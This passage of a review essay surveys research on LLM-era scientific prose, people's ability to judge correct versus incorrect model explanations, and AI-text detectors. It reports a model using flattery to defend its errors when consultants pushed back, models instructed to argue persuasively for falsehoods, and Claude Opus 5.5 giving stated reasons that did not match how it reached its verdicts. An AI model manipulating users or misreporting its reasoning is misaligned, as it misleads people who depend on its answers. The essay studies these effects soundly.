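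The output figures have a similar weakness. Authors become adopters by posting a paper, so they are more likely to do so when they are being productive. The data also end in June 2024 and mostly reflect models that are now very old.

Readers deciding which papers to open can use this reversal without knowing its cause, but only if they know which papers a model helped to write. When papers written with and without a model are mixed, the opposite trends at least partly cancel out, so complex writing is a weaker sign of good work than it used to be.

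Sophisticated language may never have been a reliable sign of good work in some fields. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, compared the most-cited tenth of papers at the NeurIPS conference with the least-cited tenth. The most-cited papers had abstracts that were slightly easier to read, by 2.1 points on the Flesch scale, and their sentences were 1.24 words shorter. All these papers had passed peer review, so the result does not contradict the finding on publication. It suggests that complexity is a poor guide to which published papers other researchers will find useful.

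### Scientific prose was already getting denser

Scientific writing as a whole has also changed, which makes any one paper's complexity less informative. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from all 44 meetings of CHI, the largest conference on how people interact with computers. Reading ease scores stayed between 35 and 40 for about 25 years after the first meeting in 1982, then fell to 32.3 by 2020 and 18.6 by 2026. Scores under 30 count as "very difficult".

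Language models did not start this decline. The share of long words began to climb at the 2021 conference, whose papers were submitted in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. But most of the drop in reading ease since 2020 came later. It fell 4.0 points between the 2020 and 2023 conferences, whose papers all predate ChatGPT, and 9.7 points between 2023 and 2026. Kosch and colleagues conclude that language models sped up an existing trend.

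Over the same period, CHI also replaced its page limit with a word limit (in 2021), nearly tripled in size and published much more research on AI. Longer papers did not use longer words, so the extra space does not explain the change by itself. The subject matter does not either, because a program that used only grammatical words such as "of" and "across" could tell a 2024–2026 paper from a 2021–2023 one about 86% of the time. The word "of" has become rarer partly because phrases like "adaptation of the user interface" have given way to "user interface adaptation", the same noun stacking that makes coding agents hard to read. The figure for 2026 comes from a single conference, and Kosch and colleagues treat it as provisional.

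Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, found a similar pattern in 638,937 preprint abstracts from AI, statistics, quantitative biology and medicine. After November 2022, reading ease worsened relative to its earlier trend in all four fields, most in AI and least in medicine, mainly because words got longer. They compared November 2022 with other possible turning points in 20 cases, and November 2022 gave the largest change in 19. But they do not attribute the change to language models, because translation software, editorial habits and fashion may also have contributed.

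Readability formulas are crude, but language models can judge the same text in the opposite way. Rangarajan and Krishnan found that the reading ease scores of NeurIPS abstracts fell from about 24 in 1987 to 13 in 2024. Six open models rated the readability of the same abstracts as roughly stable until 2022 and then improving. The researchers think the models respond to fluency and give too little weight to long words and complicated grammar. Neither method measures how well people understood the abstracts.

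### Words of certainty

Readers can tell how sure an author is from hedges such as "may" and "suggest", but not from long words. If writers now drop their hedges regardless of the evidence, confident wording also becomes a weaker signal.

*SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedges in machine-learning abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models arrived, while assertive words such as "prove" and "outperform" stayed level. The number of assertive words per hedge therefore rose from about 4.9 to 6.4. At CHI, by contrast, Kosch and colleagues found that hedges stayed level while words such as "clearly" and "demonstrate" became more common. Hubarava and Ineichen measured changes in trend and got different results in different fields.

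| Texts | Hedges | Words of certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning abstracts (*SciZoom*) | Down 23% | Level |
| CHI papers (Kosch and colleagues) | Level | Up 16% |
| AI and quantitative biology abstracts (Hubarava and Ineichen) | Trend turned downwards | No clear change in trend |
| Statistics abstracts (Hubarava and Ineichen) | Trend turned downwards | Trend turned upwards |
| Medical abstracts (Hubarava and Ineichen) | Trend turned upwards | Trend turned upwards |

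The evidence linking these changes to language models is suggestive. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) finds that hedging in engineering abstracts declined from about 2024, mostly in abstracts that a model had probably influenced. But *RIGOURATE* (2026) cites studies from 2021 and 2023 that found hedging was already declining. All these studies count words from fixed lists, so they cannot show whether an author dropped a "may" because the evidence had improved.

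### What readers can still infer from style

Polished, complex writing is no longer good evidence that its author knows the subject. This is partly a gain, because clumsy English was always an unfair reason to doubt scientists writing in a second language. But Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may now rely more on an author's reputation and institution, which would hurt many of the same scientists.

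Confident wording can still help readers decide which claims to check. *RIGOURATE* compared claims in papers with the evidence for them and found that more overstated claims used more words such as "will", "guaranteed", "fully" and "exactly". "Show" and "demonstrate" became slightly less common as overstatement increased, so they are a poor warning sign. It also helps to compare a text with others in its field. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a language model to rate the strength of claims in different journals, and found the strongest in the formal sciences and the weakest in the humanities and social sciences. "It follows that" may simply refer to a proof in a mathematics paper, but the phrase is worth checking in a study of 40 patients.

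The older experiments also suggest testing an impressive passage by removing it and seeing what the explanation loses. Without the brain scans, it is clear that the bad explanation of the curse of knowledge says only that people misjudge what others know. Eriksson's equation fails a similar test, which requires no mathematics, because none of its symbols refers to anything else in the abstract. In a full paper, a reader can check whether the author defines each symbol and uses it in the argument.

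Plain writing is not evidence of correctness either. The faulty argument that merge sort takes a constant number of steps per item used short words and simple algebra. But readers are more likely to find the error in an argument when they can follow each step.

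## How well readers tell right explanations from wrong ones

The experiments on impressive wording mostly asked people how good a text seemed. Other researchers have given people a mix of right and wrong answers from language models and asked which to believe. People who know the subject can do this well, but others do only slightly better than guessing, and explanations help them less than they tend to think.

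### Problems beyond the reader's knowledge

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge whether the model DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. High-school graduates would know enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for every correct judgment.

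The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions, which differed in what accompanied the answer:

- nothing
- the full reasoning that R1 had written before answering
- a summary of that reasoning by another model, similar to what commercial chatbots display
- a case for the answer, which a third model wrote afterwards
- a case for and against the answer, also written afterwards

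They measured false trust, which is the share of wrong answers among those that a reader accepts as correct:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

For example, someone who accepts five answers, two of them wrong, has a false trust of 40%.

| What came with the answer | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgments |
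|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Case for | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Summary of reasoning | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Case for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Even in the best conditions, people misjudged about two answers in five, when they would have misjudged about half by guessing at random.

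### Whether explanations only persuade

In Palod and colleagues' study, both R1's full reasoning and the one-sided case raised acceptance of right answers more than wrong ones. The full reasoning raised acceptance by 14.6 points for right answers and left it almost unchanged for wrong ones. The one-sided case raised it by 13.6 points for right answers and 3.8 points for wrong ones. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that both were "persuasive but not informative" because people accepted more answers regardless of whether they were right. An explanation that only persuaded would raise acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts.

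The paper's introduction also states that explanations increased false trust, but false trust was highest among people who saw no explanation. A footnote attributes this to their limited knowledge of the subject. Their knowledge probably was limited, but the people in the other conditions came from the same pool and presumably knew no more. If the difference is real, the explanations slightly helped the people who saw them.

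Chance could easily produce the seven-point gap in acceptance of wrong answers, because each figure comes from only about 100 judgments. The study therefore cannot establish that a one-sided explanation makes people accept more errors. The rise in acceptance of right answers is larger, but only just beyond what chance would often produce. The firmest result is that people accepted more than half of the wrong answers, with or without a one-sided explanation.

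Participants could not tell which explanations were helping them. They rated the one-sided case helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, more than any other kind, although a different model had written it afterward. They rated R1's own reasoning helpful only 56.5% of the time. When they found R1's reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Most of the answers whose reasoning they found unhelpful were wrong, so that rating was useful evidence of an error.

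### Arguments for and against

An argument against an answer can give readers something specific to check. Suppose someone throws a ball straight up at 20 metres per second from a balcony 5 metres high, and a problem asks how high above the ground the ball rises. The model answers 20 metres. The argument for this answer would be that the height is the speed squared divided by twice the acceleration due to gravity, or 400/20 = 20 metres. The argument against it would be that this is the height above the balcony, while the problem asks for the height above the ground. A reader who could not have solved the problem can reread the question and see that the objection is right.

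People who saw the two-sided explanation accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, the lowest share in any condition. They also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation. The summary of R1's reasoning had the same two effects, though they were smaller, but Palod and colleagues describe the two-sided explanation as the only condition with both. People who saw the full reasoning made as many correct judgments overall as those who saw the two-sided explanation, but they accepted more right answers and more wrong ones. The two-sided explanation is therefore the better choice mainly when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

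The results also depended on how well people knew the problem. Before seeing each answer, they said whether they knew the solution, might find it with time, or could not solve the problem.

| Correct judgments, by what came with the answer | "I know it" | "I might solve it" | "I cannot solve it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Case for | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Summary of reasoning | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
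| Full reasoning | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Case for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the solution did best with no explanation, although this result probably rests on few judgments because the researchers chose problems that hardly anyone could solve at once. The middle group, who may have known enough to weigh the objections, did best with the case for and against. People who could not solve the problem did slightly better with the full reasoning.

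A fluent argument against a right answer could also mislead readers, just as an argument for a wrong one does. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of the plausibility of 200 answers to common-sense questions. Model-written arguments for an answer, against it, or both changed the ratings, even though people needed no help with these questions.

### When most answers are right

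Palod and colleagues deliberately made half the answers wrong, but current models get far more than half of exam problems right. False trust depends heavily on this. Let p be the share of answers that are wrong, w the share of wrong answers that readers accept, and r the share of right answers that they accept. Then

false trust = p × w / (p × w + (1 − p) × r)

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 50 of them, or 5%, are wrong. If readers accepted answers at the same rates as in the experiment, the results would be:

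| What came with the answer | Wrong answers accepted, out of 50 | Right answers accepted, out of 950 | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | 574 | 4.5% |
| Case for | 29 | 703 | 4.0% |
| Case for and against | 23 | 643 | 3.5% |
| (Reader accepts everything) | 50 | 950 | 5.0% |

Readers given a one-sided explanation accept 58% of the wrong answers. Of all the answers they accept, 96% are right, only slightly more than the 95% that would be right if they accepted everything. They reject 21 wrong answers, but also 247 right ones.

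False trust, the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, is the more useful figure for somebody looking up a fact. Somebody responsible for catching errors, such as a code reviewer, needs to know what share of them gets through. That share does not fall just because the model makes fewer mistakes, and it may well rise, because people who expect a model to be right 95% of the time would probably accept more of its answers, right and wrong, than these participants did.

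### Length and expressions of doubt

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions at levels from high school to professional exams, and a version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions.

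The researchers paired right answers with wrong ones at random and measured how often people were more confident in the right one. Guessing would give 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right answer 59% to 60% of the time, while the models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The explanations therefore left out much of the available information about which answers were doubtful.

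Palod and colleagues' results look similar on this scale. If a tie counts as half, their participants favoured the right answer 53% of the time without an explanation and 57.5% to 60.5% of the time with one.

Steyvers and colleagues then varied the length of the explanations. The long ones typically ran from 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones from 24 to 34. The briefest gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." People trusted longer explanations more but were no better at telling which answers were right. They favoured the right answer 54% of the time with the long explanations and 57% with the briefest, a difference that could be due to chance.

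*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tested how well 28 people could predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. After they read its explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

Accurate expressions of doubt helped readers more than extra length did. Steyvers and colleagues had models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", regardless of their internal probabilities. The researchers then looked only at the cases where the wording happened to fit the probability. In those cases, readers' confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

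However, participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. A reader who learns that an answer is doubtful still has to find the right one. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of the same questions.

### Sources and contradictions

A link to a source lets readers check an answer they could not judge alone. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people use such links. Their 308 participants answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. A fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time, offered an answer with or without an explanation and three links.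 ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and the links came from the AI search engine Perplexity.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | False trust, calculated from these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 53.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 51.4% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 48.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 49.0% |

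Without an explanation, people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions with tempting wrong answers. Adding an explanation raised agreement by 11.0 points for right answers and 4.6 points for wrong ones. This effect is close to that of the one-sided case in Palod and colleagues' study, which had far fewer participants and much harder material. In both studies, explanations increased people's trust in wrong answers somewhat, but less than they increased trust in right ones.

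Readers who were shown sources agreed more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources eliminated most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers, perhaps because readers felt less need to look further.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer more often than people who had links but didn't open them (37.0% versus 24.2%), though most still got it wrong. The sources may not explain the whole difference, because the people who opened them may have been more careful anyway. The links in this study were also real, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that bad or broken links could make matters worse by making a wrong answer look authoritative.

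Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil began with "yes" but then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half. Readers could notice this by doing a rough division, without any special knowledge. People agreed with the self-contradictory explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the consistent wrong ones. Part of this difference may come from the particular questions, since only three explanations contradicted themselves. When the researchers asked people how they had decided, 19 mentioned contradictions.

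### Learning from an adviser's record

People who use the same model every day might learn how far to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments on this. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, about half on physics and the rest on probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in short text chats. In the first three experiments the adviser was GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could, using falsehoods if necessary.

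In the first four chats, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. Only some participants learned the right answer after each chat. The fifth chat tested how much trust the adviser had gained or lost.

The third experiment, with 420 psychology students, was the hardest test for the AI adviser. The last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Some students received a one-line hint from the AI instead of a chat.

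| Students who switched to the wrong answer | After four rounds of right advice | After four rounds of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, and they learned the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Chat, but they did not learn the right answers | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, and they learned the right answers | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, but they did not learn the right answers | 19% | 16% |

Students who learned the right answers relied much less on an adviser that had always been wrong. But two thirds of those with a helpful adviser trusted it enough to give up a right answer they had been almost certain of. Among students who didn't learn the right answers, the adviser's record made no reliable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

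The students noticed something wrong during the early chats. When they had not learned any answers and the adviser disagreed with them, it persuaded them in 81% of the chats where it argued for the truth and 48% of those where it argued for a falsehood. Resisting many of the false arguments did not make them warier of the same adviser later.

Wrong arguments were far more persuasive on questions that people were unsure about. The first two experiments ended with a question that the participant had little confidence in answering. Without feedback, about 90% of participants adopted the adviser's answer, whatever its record. With feedback, 61% still followed an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four. Pooling all the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that the AI adviser had an advantage of about 17 percentage points when arguing for the truth with people who were 90% confident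 in their own answer, but only about 1 point with people who were 50% confident. People mostly consult technical explanations when they are unsure, which is when this advantage nearly disappears.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who received the same instructions. Participants adopted the AI's answer in 83% of all chats and the human's in 65%. On the last question, where the adviser always disagreed with the participant, human advisers persuaded them 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. The corresponding figures for GPT-5 were 78% and 63%. The human advisers seem to have been worse at making up a convincing case, so participants could more easily recognize a false answer by its weak argument.

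These rates apply to models told to mislead people, and ordinary mistakes may be less persuasive. But a model can also defend its mistakes without such instructions. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Harvard study in which management consultants challenged errors in a model's output. The more they pushed back, the more the model used techniques such as flattery to persuade them.

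Some falsehoods are hard for a model to defend because anyone can check the right answer in one step. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days reaches half its final size. The answer is day 9, because the starter doubles once more after that. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave in during 54% of the chats, compared with 4% of AI chats overall.

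### Readers who know the subject

Engineering students did much better with problems from courses they had taken. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) first gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of questions from two standard tests of basic physics, 100 times each. It was right 76% of the time in mechanics and 57% in electricity and magnetism. On two of the mechanics questions it chose the same wrong option all 100 times, so a student who asked again to check would have received the same wrong answer.

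The researchers then showed 38 students two right and two wrong solutions by the model, each with a brief rationale. The students accepted the wrong solutions 7.9% of the time and rejected the right ones 21.1% of the time. This amounts to a false trust of about 9%, with half the solutions wrong, compared with over 40% for the high-school graduates who judged the JEE problems. (One passage of the paper describes the students as worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, but its counts show the reverse.)

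Knowledge of the subject probably explains much of this success, since these questions test the most basic ideas in an introductory course. But the students also had reason to be suspicious, because before the task they answered a survey question about how confident they were that they could detect AI hallucinations. That suspicion may be why they rejected a fifth of the right solutions. More frequent AI users made more mistakes, but that correlation rests on four problems and does not show whether heavy use weakens judgment or weaker students use AI more.

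Explanations can also help people who are not experts, if the problem gives them what they need to check the reasoning. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, which asks readers to reason from a short text. When people saw only the AI's answer, they agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right and recovered from the error 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. Adding the model's explanation raised these figures to 89.2% and 47.5%, while explanations by human experts raised them only to 68.3% and 36.2%. LSAT readers can check each step against the text, but someone who has forgotten their chemistry has no such text to check a JEE solution against.

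In two older studies of ChatGPT, how well readers judged physics answers also depended on how much physics they knew. In *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?* (2023), 102 first- and second-year students rated the official solution more accurate than ChatGPT's answers on two fairly familiar questions. On a harder question about fluids, which was new to most of them, they rated one of ChatGPT's answers as accurate as the official solution. In *Unreflected Acceptance* (2023), expert physicists judged about 22% of ChatGPT's answers correct, far fewer than students did. Models have improved a lot since then, but students still get questions about things they haven't seen before.

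Experts miss errors too, even visible ones. Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026), in *Understanding on the Edge*, asked 27 software professionals, with a median of ten years' experience, to rate GPT-4.1's explanations of how small changes in a program's input affect its output. One explanation claimed that going from the year 199 to 200 changed the year in the output from three digits to four. But the outputs shown just above it, "0199-08-05" and "0200-08-05", both had four-digit years. The median correctness rating was 3 out of 5 ("neither agree nor disagree"). Some participants spotted the error, and the explanation scored lower than the others. But the survey took over an hour on average and required 80 ratings, so others may have stopped checking closely, which is also a problem for reviewers of long AI-generated documents.

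*EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts would catch errors planted in some of an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. The experts missed 56% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. The high-school graduates who read a one-sided case for the JEE answers accepted about the same share of wrong answers, but they rejected 26% of the right ones. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the experts seem to have done better only in raising fewer false alarms.

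Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) inserted errors into GPT-5's reasoning and cautions that how people check may depend on the type of error and where it occurs. Partly correct answers may be especially difficult to judge. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten specialists assessed a model's answers to questions about research papers. All ten noticed incorrect answers without prompting, and five worried that non-experts would believe the plausible-sounding ones.

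## Recognising machine authorship, and why it does not settle reliability

Readers who cannot judge an explanation sometimes try to find out whether a machine wrote it. They can look for tells, which are words, phrases or sentence patterns much more common in machine-written text than in human text. They can also use an AI-text detector, which is software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. Either method can work very well, but neither tests whether the text is correct.

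### Tells change with each model

*Signs of AI writing*, a guide by some of Wikipedia's volunteer editors, collects examples from the encyclopedia's articles and drafts. One article describes the founding of a Catalan statistics office as "a pivotal moment". In another, a gallery "serves as" an exhibition space, where most people would write "is". The guide attributes such wording to models' tendency to produce whatever is statistically common. For example, "inventor of the first train-coupling device" might become "a revolutionary titan of industry", which sounds grander but contains less information.

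The guide also lists typical words by period. "Delve" and "tapestry" belong to 2023 and early 2024, "showcasing" to the two years after that, and "dependable", "quietly" and "steady" to the GPT-6 models of late 2026.

The largest count of tells comes from Graphite, a digital marketing agency. Graphite has published its data, but it is not a disinterested source because it sells services to companies that want to be found online. Its study, *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), compared 10,000 human articles with articles on the same topics by nine models. Only 45% of the tells found in GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were common to both. Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, and Astra used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

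Signs of machine authorship can quickly become outdated, as the em dash shows. Franzen (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that Claude Opus 5 used 2.92 em dashes per 1,000 words, close to the human rate. Opus 5.5 used 0.015, or about one in every 67,000 words. Readers who still treat em dashes as a sign of AI will therefore mostly suspect text written by people and older models.

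Graphite counts a phrase as a tell if models use it at least twice as often as people do. One such phrase is weak evidence that a machine wrote a particular document. Suppose a phrase appears in 2% of machine-written articles and 1% of human ones, and half of all articles are machine-written. Finding it raises the chance that an article is machine-written from 50% to only 67%. Many tells together are much stronger evidence, as Wikipedia's guide points out.

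### How well people spot machine-written text

Most people are poor at recognising machine-written text, but some are excellent. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, ran five experiments with 60 articles each. Half the articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and a model wrote the other half to match their titles and subtitles. In the first experiment, four people who did not use language models for writing flagged 57% of the model's articles as machine-written, but also about half of the human ones. They did little better than guessing, yet their average confidence was 4 out of 5. Five people who often used models for writing caught 93% of the model's articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. Across all five experiments, the majority verdict of these five was wrong for only one of the 300 articles.

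The researchers recruited four of the five because their backgrounds resembled that of an early participant who had done extremely well, so the result shows what skilled readers can do rather than how regular chatbot users typically perform. One of the five recognised only 5 of the 30 AI-written articles in the experiment that added a new model, o1-pro. That reader took slang and contractions as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both often.

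The less experienced readers treated unusual words and a neutral tone as signs of AI. Both are common in technical writing, so these readers would probably wrongly accuse many scientists of using AI. Russell and colleagues tested only journalism, but Wikipedia's guide cites a 2025 study of German theses in which people correctly identified 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

### How a trained classifier works

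One kind of detector learns from examples. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, describe how they built theirs:

1. They took 3,164 abstracts that the journal *PNAS* had published before ChatGPT existed, and had a language model rewrite each one. Because each pair covers the same research, the classifier cannot succeed by learning which topics machines write about.
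2. They gave the abstracts to RoBERTa, a small language model with 125 million adjustable numbers, and trained it to label each one as human or machine-written. Whenever it leaned the wrong way, the training program adjusted those numbers slightly. Nobody told it which words to look for.
3. They ran the trained classifier on about 31,000 other human abstracts and set a threshold that only 1% of them exceeded.
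4. The detector then flagged any new abstract that scored above the threshold.

Raising the threshold protects more human authors but misses more machine-written text. Pangram, the detector that did best in most recent tests, is also a trained classifier. Its *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) notes that most documents are easy to classify, so the classifier soon learns little from seeing more of them. The developers therefore search for difficult examples and train it on those.

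A trained classifier, like a reader who looks for older models' habits such as "delve", can fail when a new model writes differently from the ones it learned from. Nakajima and Mizuno tested this with 23 model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. Detectors trained only on a company's earlier versions caught more than 85% of the rewrites by 18 of the 20 versions that had predecessors. But they caught only 26.6% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two versions whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'.

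Keeping a separate detector for every version does not solve the problem. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran all 23 detectors, 11.9% of the human abstracts were flagged by at least one, because each detector made different mistakes. A single detector trained on all 23 versions flagged only 0.8% of the human abstracts but missed a third of the abstracts by Muse-Glimmer.

### How a probability-based detector works

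Other detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model reads it and calculates, for each word, the probability it would have given that word after the ones before it. The detector combines these into a figure called perplexity:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n words. If a phrase has three words and each had a probability of 0.5, its perplexity is 2, as if the writer had chosen between two equally likely words each time. If the third word had a probability of only 0.004, the perplexity would be 10.

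Models mostly generate words to which they assign a high probability, so low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. Some detectors also measure burstiness, which is how much predictability varies through the text, because people tend to mix predictable passages with surprising ones. According to the research group Epoch AI, the detector GPTZero relies on both measures.

This approach does not require examples from every new model, but it can misclassify plain human writing as machine-written, because a standard definition or a routine description of a laboratory method is predictable whoever writes it.

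### Recent tests of detectors

Early detectors of AI-generated text deserved their bad reputation. In 2023 Debora Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 of them, and none reached 80% accuracy. OpenAI withdrew its detector that July because it was not accurate enough.

The best commercial detectors are now far better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found near-zero error rates for Pangram. They tested 1,992 human passages, including news articles, product reviews and CVs, and text of the same kinds by four models, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near-perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*. Open-source detectors did much worse, misclassifying up to 78% of human text, according to a University of Chicago summary of the study, BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025).

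In later tests, Pangram rarely flagged human writing, but estimates of how much machine writing it misses vary. Epoch AI used passages of about 500 words from blogs, fiction and scientific papers. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) used web pages from a control period in which AI-generated text should have been rare. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Pangram, pooled documents from 24 public collections in *Frontier models need only one text*.

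| Test | Human texts that Pangram flagged | Machine texts that it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 0 of 495 | None written from a simple request, 10% of those in a particular author's style |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 1 of 5,000 | 6.5% to 79.8% of rewritten abstracts, depending on the model |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 2 of 20,100 | 29% of texts in languages other than English |
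| Desai and colleagues | 0 of 9,687 | 3% of texts written entirely by AI |

A detector that wrongly flags 0.6% of human texts would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 495 passages, so zero errors in that test does not mean that the true rate is zero. The larger tests limit the plausible error rate much more tightly, at least for text like the passages they used.

Pangram's miss rates differ so much partly because the tests used different kinds of text and different versions of Pangram. Desai and colleagues' 3% miss rate is for documents in which a model supplied both the ideas and the wording. In Nakajima and Mizuno's test, models restated findings that human scientists had already written up, and Pangram missed four in five of Muse-Glimmer's versions. More generally, rewriting can make machine-written text harder to detect.

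AI-generated technical writing seems to be especially hard to detect. In Epoch AI's test of machine-written passages in a particular author's style, Pangram missed 25% of the scientific passages but only 1% of the fiction. GPTZero and Originality.ai also did worst on science. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that Pangram detected only 32.4% of machine-written proofs when given text extracted from a PDF. A detector's failure to flag a proof or a scientific abstract is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote it.

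General-purpose models can now detect AI-generated text too. In May 2026, people mocked the literary magazine *Granta* for asking Claude whether AI had written a story the magazine had published. Desai and colleagues gave later models a document and a simple prompt asking whether AI had written it. Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the fully AI-generated documents, the same share as Pangram, and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human-written ones.

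Such models also give reasons, but these may not reflect how they reached their verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date too early for AI. When the researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026, at most four of its verdicts changed, no more than when they repeated the request without changing the text.

### Short, edited and second-language writing

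In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (deBoer, 2026), the writer Freddie deBoer says a reader wrongly accused him of using AI in an essay. Pangram labelled one section of about 300 words as entirely AI-written with high confidence, but labelled the whole 5,000-word essay, including that section, as entirely human. When he split the section into smaller pieces, it labelled those human too.

This may have happened because of how Pangram processes text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) explains that it divides a text into segments and scores each one before giving an overall label, so the same sentences can be grouped with different text. One writer's experience cannot show how common such contradictions are, and Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram's error rates mostly stayed low even for passages under 50 words. But that experience is a good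 reason not to test an essay one suspicious paragraph at a time.

Whether a detector is right about edited text depends on what counts as AI-written. When a model lightly edited human-written abstracts dating from 2013 to 2015, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026). Neither flagged any of the unedited originals. The flags are correct if "AI-written" means that a model changed the wording, but wrong if it means that a model wrote the abstract. Adding a "mixed" label does not remove the difficulty. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), both Pangram and GPTZero wrongly flagged very few essays as "AI", but noticeably more when "mixed" also counted as AI.

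Early detectors most often wrongly flagged the work of people writing in a second language as machine-written. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors flagged more than half of the essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but almost none by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that all seven got wrong had especially low perplexity. When the researchers simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them, which suggests that limited vocabulary was a cause.

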